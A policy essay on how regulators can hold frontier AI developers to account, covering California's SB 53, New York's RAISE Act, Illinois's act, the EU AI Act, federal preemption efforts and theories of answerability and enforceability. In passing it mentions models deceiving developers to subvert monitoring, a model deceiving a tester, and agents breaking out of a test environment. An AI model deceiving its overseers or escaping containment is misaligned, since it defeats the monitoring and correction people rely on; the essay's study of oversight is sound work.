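# Disclosure Duties and Sanctioning Powers: What a Regulator Needs to Hold Frontier AI Developers to Account

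## Who frontier AI developers are and who can call them to account

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots and write software. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known examples. The European Union and several US states have passed laws that require these companies to explain how they assess and limit the dangers of their models, and that let officials impose consequences if they fail to. The official who can require an explanation is not always the one who can act on it. Of the roughly ten public bodies involved at the end of 2026, some hold both powers, some hold only one, and some hold neither.

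### The legal definition

The definition that US states now share comes from California's Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. The bill's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to do that many. The count includes the original training run and whatever the developer adds later, such as fine-tuning on narrower data. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer, so a developer can qualify before its model exists.

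SB 53 classes a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small subsidiary of a rich parent is large, but a well-funded start-up with few sales can train a frontier model without being so. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Other frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each release and report serious incidents, but they don't face the law's civil penalties. New York and Illinois adopted the same revenue and compute thresholds, and their main penalty clauses also apply only to large developers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has no revenue test and sets a lower compute threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations.

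Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's compute figure, so California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. Meanwhile, developers decide for themselves whether they meet the definitions. National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, advises them to record their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and any exceptions they rely on in a memorandum.

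### Why outsiders depend on the developer

These laws concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user.

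Developers hold most of the evidence about such risks. This includes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs), the results of internal tests, and logs of what staff and automated agents do with the model. Outsiders can put questions to a released model, but usually only through safeguards that mask what it could do without them. They cannot question an unreleased model at all, and developers use their models internally before they sell them. SB 53 requires developers to report, among other incidents, a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If the developer does not notice such an incident, or notices and does not report it, no regulator will learn of it by examining the product.

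California's legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily published safety frameworks (written rules for measuring and responding to severe risks), but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, according to AGORA's copy of the findings. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory for the government and the public to have timely and accurate information. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same wording. Neither set of findings cites a case in which a developer's silence did harm, so they are better evidence of the lawmakers' reasoning than of the size of the problem.

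Regulators can also learn about problems from a developer's employees. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. New York's act has no such provision, but the state's Attorney General issued an alert in September 2026 urging workers at AI companies to come forward, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

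### The bodies that can ask

California's powers are the oldest among the states. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the bill list of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which ordinarily deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Frontier developers send the Office their incident reports, and large developers also send periodic summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The Office must review the incident reports and may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under the act. SB 53 does not require the Office to tell the Attorney General what it receives, and it adds no power to demand documents beyond the prescribed filings.

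New York's counterpart is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law; it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers' disclosures go to the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays its share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, though the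 statute itself requires only basic details such as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. The office may require further information in the statement, but how much is not yet settled.

New York is still assembling the staff and procedures to use these powers. DIGIT's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and a spokeswoman gave no details of how the state would proceed against companies that ignore it, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, as reported in Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). In late November her office was still looking for attorneys to staff it. DIGIT can get technical help from a new evaluation centre at Binghamton University.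 The centre is backed by $55 million in donations and capital and will help review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report incidents to the state's Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General at the same time, so the Attorney General, who can sue, does not have to wait for the agency to pass the report on. Large developers need a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and from 1 January 2028 they must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

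State attorneys general can also use older laws. According to Legal 500, many states have sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few have filed or are considering actions over AI agents that intruded into other people's websites, mostly under general consumer protection statutes.

The European Commission has the widest formal powers of any body in this section. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, conduct its own evaluations of models, fine providers, and require them to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it.

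The US Federal Trade Commission has no mandate specific to frontier AI. It relies on the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which now forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency can order a company to file a special report or hand over documents, and it can go to court to stop a practice, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under that prohibition. A developer that published false claims about its safety measures could fall under the same prohibition.

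Two government institutes know more about frontier models than most regulators do, but have less authority over them. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US announced its own institute, within the Commerce Department, the same month as Britain and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both institutes test models, some before release, under agreements with the developers. Neither government gave its institute a statutory right to demand a model that a developer declines to hand over.

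| Body | Legal basis and start | What it may ask | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53, 1 January 2026 | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Review reports and pass them on; publish anonymised totals |
| California Attorney General | SB 53, 1 January 2026 | Receives employees' reports | Sue large developers for civil penalties |
| New York DIGIT | RAISE Act, 1 January 2027 | Incident reports; internal-use summaries; disclosure statement | Make rules; pass reports on; proceed against unregistered developers |
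| New York Attorney General | RAISE Act, 1 January 2027 | Reports that DIGIT forwards | Sue large developers for civil penalties |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency | Safety Measures Act, 1 January 2027 | Incident reports; internal-use summaries; disclosure statement; audit reports from 2028 | Pass reports on; levy a daily penalty for a missing or false statement |
| Illinois Attorney General | Safety Measures Act, 1 January 2027 | Incident reports; audit reports from 2028 | Sue large developers for civil penalties |
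| European Commission | EU AI Act, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Documents; access to the model for evaluation | Fine; require restriction or withdrawal |
| US Federal Trade Commission | FTC Act of 1914, as amended | Special reports; documents | Seek court orders; seek penalties for breach of an existing order |
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute of its own; founded 2023 | Access by agreement | Test, publish and advise |
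| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No statutory power to compel; announced 2023 | Access by agreement | Test, publish and advise |

### The federal attempt to override the states

Six of those ten bodies get their powers over frontier developers from state law, and the federal government has spent more than a year trying to override state law on AI. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is known as preemption, but Congress has so far not passed a law that would preempt state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

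The White House then tried to curb state AI laws without a statute. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. In February 2026 the administration wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI bill resembling California's was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

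Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has consistently argued that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). His argument is strong on the executive order, which calls for lawsuits and attaches conditions to funding but does not repeal any law. The commission's theory is harder to judge. Colorado rewrote its act before any court had ruled on the suits against it. The Utah letter suggests that federal pressure can work without legal force, at least on a bill that has not yet passed.

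A statute could preempt state laws, which the order cannot do. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those three subjects are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

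Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which changed the bill's prospects. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn section 9(b) into "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of November. The new majorities take their seats in January and will control the committees' subpoenas. Democrats have signalled that their oversight will cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

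At the start of December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in Washington on 1 December at which the industry's representative, Matt Schruers, asked for one harmonised national approach and Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." These positions may be closer than they sound, because all three state acts already let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, once the state has designated one. Developers cannot use this option until a suitable federal standard exists.

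The state laws stand for now, but on December 31, 2026, California's will be the only one of the three in force. A developer that wants to withhold information will face some officials who may receive its reports but cannot sue, others who can sue but may never see them, and institutes that see a good deal because the developer lets them.

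## Answerability and enforceability, the two components of accountability

Political scientists call the two powers that American states have divided among their officials answerability and enforceability. A party is answerable if it must explain its conduct to someone. The relationship also has enforceability if that person or body, or an ally, can impose consequences for the conduct or for a refusal to explain it. Scholars developed both ideas for government officials such as ministers, police chiefs and generals. The ideas apply fairly well to companies, but so does an old dispute about whether an official who can only ask questions is holding anyone to account.

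### The two definitions

The political scientist Andreas Schedler divided accountability into answerability and enforcement in "Conceptualizing Accountability" (1999). He defined answerability as the obligation of public officials "to inform about and to explain what they are doing". Enforcement is the capacity of the bodies that oversee them "to impose sanctions on powerholders who have violated their public duties". A is fully accountable to B if A must tell B about its past or future actions, justify them, and be punished for any misconduct.

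Answerability requires a developer to inform the regulator and to justify its decisions. For example, a developer might report that a new model gave testers working help with a cyberattack, then explain why it released the model anyway. Without the explanation, the regulator would have to guess whether anyone at the company weighed the risk, and it could not check the explanation without the facts.

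Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, divide answerability between two parties. One must be able and willing to reveal its reasons, and the other must be entitled to ask for them. They imagine a public employee who ranks job applicants with software after poor training that left her unaware of its limitations. She can truthfully say that the software looked fair and accurate and that she had no time for anything better. No reasonable listener should accept this, because she doesn't know that the software is unsuited to the post or why it ranks people as it does. Her managers, who pushed her to use it, owe the rejected applicant no explanation. Frontier developers can also be unable to answer, since a company may be willing to explain why its model deceived a tester but not know the reason.

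Schedler lists what one party owes another, and Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes how the two interact. An actor, either a person or an organisation, owes an account to a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The actor first tells the forum what it did, and explains and justifies its conduct if something has gone wrong. The forum then questions the actor and may dispute the facts or the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

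Lawmakers can easily leave out the debate that should come between disclosure and sanction. If a developer's incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services left the cause unclear, SB 53 would not entitle the office to a further explanation.

Bovens also requires that the actor be under an obligation, so that it is not free to offer whatever account it likes. The obligation may be informal, as with press conferences, or even self-imposed, as with voluntary audits. The safety frameworks that developers published before any law required them could therefore count as account-giving. They fit his condition badly, though, because a company can usually rewrite a duty it has imposed on itself.

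Schedler and Bovens also differ on timing. Schedler includes future actions in accountability, whereas Bovens treats it as retrospective. Bovens qualifies this by noting that people adjust decisions they expect to answer for, and that a parliamentary committee may make a minister defend a position before he takes it to Brussels. Schedler's version suits frontier AI better because a regulator worried about catastrophe wants to hear the developer's reasons before the release.

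### Transparency, responsibility, liability and control

Bovens compares the popular use of "accountability" to a dustbin full of good intentions. Four other ideas often end up in it.

Transparency makes information available without giving anyone in particular the right to question it. A developer that posts its test results on its website is being transparent, but a reader who finds a gap in them can't make the company fill it. Jonathan Fox, who studies how citizens hold governments to account, distinguishes two kinds of transparency in "The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability" (2007). Transparency is "opaque" if the published information does not show how an institution behaves in practice, or turns out to be unreliable. It is "clear" if the information shows what the institution did and who was responsible. Only clear transparency helps much with answerability,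 which Fox calls soft accountability. Hard accountability adds sanctions, compensation or remedies, which publication alone does not bring about. Fox observed that transparency is supposed to work through shame, which limits its effect on the shameless. Publication can still be useful, because a forum with powers of its own may depend on what others have published.

A person can act responsibly without having to answer to anyone, as when an engineer delays a release because she thinks the model is dangerous and nobody ever asks her why. Many people would call her accountable too, but *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is a quality we praise in people and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement in which one party answers to another. A law can supply only the mechanism, though a company may have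 the virtue without being subject to it.

Liability is a duty to bear the cost of harm. A company that settles a lawsuit under a confidentiality agreement pays the injured person without explaining anything to the public. A court case can produce an account, since judges can order the parties to hand over evidence, but a settlement often ends the case before that evidence becomes public.

Bovens uses "control" to mean having power over someone, including through direct orders and financial incentives. He treats accountability as one form of control among several. Other forms don't require anyone to explain their conduct, as when a speed limiter on a lorry controls how fast the driver goes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control more strictly, as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the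 decision and prevent or interrupt the action while this can still change the outcome. It also requires that they answer for failing to use that capacity. This definition highlights a weakness in any purely retrospective scheme, since a forum that asks good questions and imposes a heavy fine after an irreversible accident will not have prevented that accident.

### The dispute over sanctions

Schedler is usually grouped with those who make sanctions part of the definition, but he does not require them in every case. Fernandez Torne (2015) explains in *Truth Commissions and the Accountability Relationships They Generate* that Schedler regards accountability as a "radial" concept, with a central case that has all the features and secondary cases that lack one or more but still count as accountability. His examples of answerability with little enforcement are the truth commissions of Chile and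 South Africa, which investigated abuses under earlier regimes and relied on public exposure as a mild punishment. His example of the reverse is elections, in which voters can remove a politician whether or not the politician has explained anything.

Chile's commission is the better example of the two. President Patricio Aylwin set it up in April 1990, a month after taking office, and it could investigate and recommend but not punish. South Africa's commission could offer a large reward for disclosure, because its amnesty committee could protect people from prosecution, even for murder, if they fully disclosed their politically motivated crimes.

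Bovens is firmer, holding that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, distinguishes holding someone to account from merely receiving information. He writes that the actor "may face consequences" rather than "sanctions", because the latter word would exclude ombudsmen and bias the concept towards punishment. These consequences include fines, a minister's resignation and, more informally, having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Forums may also reward good conduct. Kun (2025) agrees more bluntly in *Can AI be Accountable?*, writing that "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." The introduction to the handbook *Public Accountability* traces the word to bookkeeping, where giving an account meant telling a story under some obligation and with some consequence in view.

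Mark Philp took the opposite view in "Delimiting Democratic Accountability" (2009). He held that a person is accountable for a matter if another person or body can require them to give information about their conduct in it and to explain or justify that conduct. He treated the power to punish as a separate question of institutional design. His reason was practical, as he warned that a body that presses its demands too hard may get only a ritual "appearance of conformity". On his account, sanctions can damage the accountability they are meant to secure, so it would be awkward to include them in its definition.

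Philp's use of the word "require" raises a difficulty. If a developer can ignore a regulator's demand without consequence, the regulator's right to require an account is hard to distinguish from a right to request one. Lindberg, a political scientist who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of "accountability" in the literature, rejects the radial reading as too broad. According to Kun, he argues that accountability includes only sanctions for failing to answer or answering inadequately, which excludes punishment for the conduct itself. This gives Philp's "require" some force without making every forum judge the merits of the conduct.

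Jane Mansbridge objects, in "A Contingency Theory of Accountability" (2014), that accountability can rest on trust where there are good grounds for it, for instance where people already want to do what the public wants of them. Such people give their reasons because they want others to understand and correct them. Monitoring and punishing them costs money and may weaken the motives that made them trustworthy. Where there are good grounds for distrust, Mansbridge prefers sanctions. Most institutions need a mix of trust and sanctions.

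Her argument depends on whether outsiders can know an actor's motives, and whether those motives decide what it does. Voters can choose a representative whose record they know, but the public does not choose who trains frontier models. A developer's good motives may also not decide what it does. In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies declared that the pace of improvement was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues take them at their word. If the declaration is true, a sincere developer could still act against its own judgement because its competitors would carry on, so a regulator that trusted its sincerity could predict little about its next release.

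Part of this dispute is about words. If bad publicity counts as a consequence, almost any public explanation satisfies Bovens's last condition, because giving the account in public is also the penalty. Loi and Spielkamp find the requirement too restrictive unless "sanction" includes moral blame and lost customers. A substantive disagreement remains over whether the forum, or another body working with it, must be able to choose to impose the consequence. The narrower test, which requires this power, is more useful for judging a regulator, because officials can decide to seek a fine but can't control whether newspapers or customers care.

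### Three hard cases

An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies and usually can only recommend a remedy. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman has the High Court's powers to summon witnesses and obtain documents, so it can insist on answers. In March 2024 it found that the Department for Work and Pensions had failed to give women born in the 1950s adequate notice of a rise in their pension age, and it recommended compensation. It expected the department to refuse, so it laid the report before Parliament and asked Parliament to intervene. In December 2024 the government accepted the finding of maladministration and apologised, but it declined to pay compensation and gave its reasons.

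The women got an explanation and an apology, but no money. Bovens would still count the ombudsman as part of an accountability relationship, because he allows another body to impose the consequences, and Parliament can put pressure on ministers. Schedler would also accept this as accountability, though without enforcement. Fox would call it soft accountability. Fernandez Torne argues that a government that rejects a truth commission's recommendation and explains why has still been answerable, but if it stays silent, there is neither answerability nor enforcement.

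The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents in aviation and other transport. It can't fine an airline, ground an aircraft or revoke a pilot's licence, as the Federal Aviation Administration can. But the Board can issue subpoenas for witnesses and records, and a federal court can punish anyone who defies an order to comply. The Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department and give reasons for rejecting any of them. Airlines and manufacturers have no general duty to adopt what the Board recommends.

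The Board's investigation of a door panel that blew off a Boeing 737 in January 2024 shows the strengths and limits of this arrangement. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee on 6 March that after two months Boeing had still not named the workers on the team responsible for the doors. Boeing supplied the names that day. However, a subpoena cannot obtain records that were never made, and Boeing told investigators that it had no record of the work on the panel.

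The Board is a less difficult case than it first appears. It meets Philp's definition and Lindberg's condition that a refusal to answer must carry a sanction. Even Kun can accept it, since he allows that the sanction may punish a refusal to respond. However, the Board lacks any penalty for unsafe conduct. Writers who ask whether an institution "has sanctions" often confuse these two penalties, but a legislature can grant either without the other.

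A regulator that can impose fines but receives no information fails Bovens's definition at the first stage, in which the actor gives an account of its conduct. Schedler's radial concept would still count this as accountability, as it does elections, but the comparison is weak. Voters live with the results of a government's decisions and can judge some of them without hearing the government's account. Similarly, a traffic camera can support a fine because the offence happens in plain view. A regulator of frontier AI cannot see tests on an unreleased model or agents working inside the developer's own network. Without disclosure, it could punish a developer only after visible harm, which would be close to liability.

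A regulator can have every power it needs on paper and still fail to act because the relevant information never reaches its officials. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about a change to the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The FAA could have required different pilot training if it had known the truth. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out, in discussing the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, that the agency had let Boeing check its own aircraft.

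### One body in each cell

The grid below groups four bodies by the powers they hold. To keep the comparison clear, its columns include only consequences for the conduct itself, not the safety board's power to pursue people who refuse to answer.

| | Can attach consequences to conduct | Cannot attach consequences to conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Can require an account** | Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) | US National Transportation Safety Board |
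| **Cannot require an account** | Voters in a US congressional election | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |

FINMA can question a bank at length and, in the extreme case, withdraw its licence. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, it raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never withdrew the licence, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The grid records the powers a body has, and the body may use far fewer of them.

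Voters can remove a member of Congress but cannot legally force the member to explain anything. Few regulators are deliberately given the power to sanction without the power to demand answers, because legislatures that grant a power to fine usually grant some power to demand documents too.

The UN General Assembly's scientific panel published a brief in September 2026 on how OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, but no developer has to answer the panel's questions. The UK AI Security Institute is in the same legal position, although developers give it access that lets it see much more.

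The European Commission's powers over AI developers put it with FINMA. California's Office of Emergency Services meets only part of the condition for the upper row, because it receives information but has no general right to justification. The state's Attorney General can sue, but if the Office of Emergency Services does not pass on what it learns, SB 53 leaves him close to the voters' position, apart from employees' reports and whatever he can obtain under other laws. Accountability is still possible when the two components are split between officials. Bovens allows one body to ask and another to punish, provided that the second receives what the first learns, as happens with incident reports in Illinois.

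### Applying the scheme to AI

Schedler's definitions concern public officials, and Fernandez Torne puts the state on at least one side of every accountability relationship. Officials owe an account partly because the public delegated power to them, which it has not done with frontier developers. Bovens's definition applies more easily to developers because it does not require the forum to be the actor's principal, meaning the party on whose behalf the actor works. A court, for example, is not the principal of the people who appear before it. A developer's obligation can rest on a statute and on the risks its work creates for others.

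Kun applies the three stages to AI as a chain of steps. A person delegates a task to an AI system, a forum asks for an explanation, and the system or a responsible party responds. Debate, judgement and sanction follow, and the last step is a change to the system. Kun adds that step because he sees better future conduct as the purpose of accountability and punishment as only a means to it. He notes that work on accountable AI concentrates on requests and responses and often leaves out the debate. He also compares his chain with a scheme that Ojewale and colleagues based on interviews with experts and a review of 435 audit-related tools. They treat "audit advocacy" as the sanction stage, in which auditors publicise their findings and hope that others act on them. By the narrower test, these auditors are seeking a sanction from someone else.

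Kun's examples are sometimes about the AI system and sometimes about the company behind it. He remarks that today's AI often can't be questioned or sanctioned, but a regulator can question and fine the developer instead, and ask for the system's logs as evidence. Treating the company as the accountable party also prevents it from using the system's opacity as a complete excuse.

When a company's decision passes through many committees and desks, outsiders can't tell who contributed what or whom to blame. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a whole, or it can work out each person's share of the blame, which is fairer but much slower. Frontier AI laws mostly take the first approach and penalise the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record that names a person for every consequential decision and shows who challenged it beforehand and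 whether anyone could still have stopped it. The record is meant to prevent anyone from later claiming that the decision belonged to no one. They don't intend the named person to carry the blame for a failure of the whole institution.

In their terms, such a record provides answerability, and it becomes accountability only if the explanation can lead to correction, remediation, institutional change or, where warranted, a sanction. Their list of consequences is broad, like Bovens's, but each item requires someone to act. Loi and Spielkamp found a corresponding weakness in the forum's role when they analysed 16 guidelines for the use of AI in public administration. Some guidelines described processes that amount to auditing, but they thought the debate needed more clarity about what auditors were entitled to and what the audits were for.

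Rosenbacke and colleagues first ask developers to publish, because a company can do that alone and at once. They acknowledge that publication is only a start, and that giving an outsider the power to stop a model would require a contract and eventually a law. Publication alone may not even amount to answerability under Bovens's definition. The company chooses what to publish and addresses it to everyone, so no particular reader has the right to ask follow-up questions.

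## What a duty to disclose requires and what it leaves hidden

A company under a disclosure duty can no longer choose whether to publish anything. How much the duty reveals depends on who receives the information, what triggers the duty, and whether the company must give the reasons for a decision or only the facts.

Anyone can read a public document, including researchers and competitors who understand it better than most officials would, so the developer will leave out whatever might help a thief or a rival. Developers can be franker in confidential filings, but the public then has to trust the officials who read them. The three American state laws use both kinds of disclosure, and all three exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests. California's legislature justified its exemption by finding that releasing these documents could threaten public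 safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Some disclosure duties apply on a schedule, some when a developer releases a model, and some after an accident. Under a duty to answer on demand, the regulator chooses the subject, as the forum does in the questioning stage that Bovens describes. The European Commission can demand answers in this way, but the state acts give regulators almost no such power. In New York and Illinois, a developer's contact person receives officials' inquiries, but neither state's act requires the developer to answer them.

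### The duties in the four laws

The main public document is the safety framework. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish one covering ten subjects and to follow it. These include the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its precautions, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

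The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same ten subjects as California's law but requires developers to describe them "in detail". The law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, nonetheless treats the two states' framework duties as identical. The Illinois General Assembly kept California's wording.

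Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Much of the required content is trivial: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put this in a system card, the technical document developers usually publish with a new model. Illinois calls for machine-readable summaries so that outsiders can check the claims more easily. None of the three states requires publication before release, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object first.

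Large developers must send officials a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York and Illinois the state agency must agree to a different schedule. The duty covers only assessments the developer has made, so a developer that makes none has nothing to summarise, although it may then be breaking its own framework.

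California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An ordinary report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

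The whistleblower clauses create the only channel that the company does not control. In California, staff who work on critical risks can take a concern to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and inform officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in the report. If an employee who suffers retaliation shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. In Illinois, employees can also report to the state's emergency agency. In New York, employees rely on general labour law.

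The EU's AI Act directs more of its disclosure to officials. Providers must keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested a model, and give it to the Commission on request. They must also publish a summary of their training data and, if the model carries systemic risk, report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Companies that sign it write a general safety and security framework, and produce a detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. The act also extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of it.

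### Which clauses require reasons

SB 53 requires a developer to explain why it materially changed its framework, why it redacted a published document, and why an event it reports qualifies as an incident. Only the first explanation concerns a decision about safety, and the developer can publish it up to 30 days after the change. New York and Illinois copied all three clauses.

None of the three acts requires a developer to explain why it released a model. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy, and the transparency report must summarise the results of those assessments. Suppose a developer's tests find that a model gives novices substantial help with growing a pathogen, and the company releases the model with a filter on biology questions. A reader of the report could learn about the tests and the filter but not why the company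 thought the filter was good enough.

Illinois comes somewhat closer, because from 2028 an independent auditor must describe any material deviation from the act's framework and reporting rules and give the rationale for it. But that rationale covers only departures from the rules, and a developer can follow its own framework fully and still release something dangerous. The EU's code goes further than any of the state laws because signatories must justify in the Model Report why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. New York could move in that direction without new legislation, since its act lets the state's AI office, DIGIT, consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident.

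For now, the state laws mostly require companies to provide information, which is half of what Schedler called answerability. The other half, justification, depends largely on what a company chooses to put in its system card.

### The case for starting with disclosure

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, start from an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that legislating early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may expose the public to serious harm. They think SB 53 eases the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the claims. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models first outlined this "trust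 but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom had asked the group's leaders for advice after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a pro-market think tank, also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology. A statute that named a particular test for dangerous capabilities might be obsolete before the first lawsuit under it. A duty on developers to publish and follow their current methods does not go out of date in the same way, and it makes their voluntary promises legally binding. A mistake in a disclosure duty is also easier to correct. If a legislature demands the wrong document, companies do some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a badly chosen technical standard could push the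 whole industry towards an inferior safety method.

This reasoning has persuaded people well beyond California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around publishing and implementing safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws already passed. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures" within weeks of its signing. This agreement shows that legislators can pass such laws, but not that the laws produce good evidence. The endorsements are also not all independent. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the California working group and then worked on the Carnegie report that recommends the group's approach, before moving to Anthropic.

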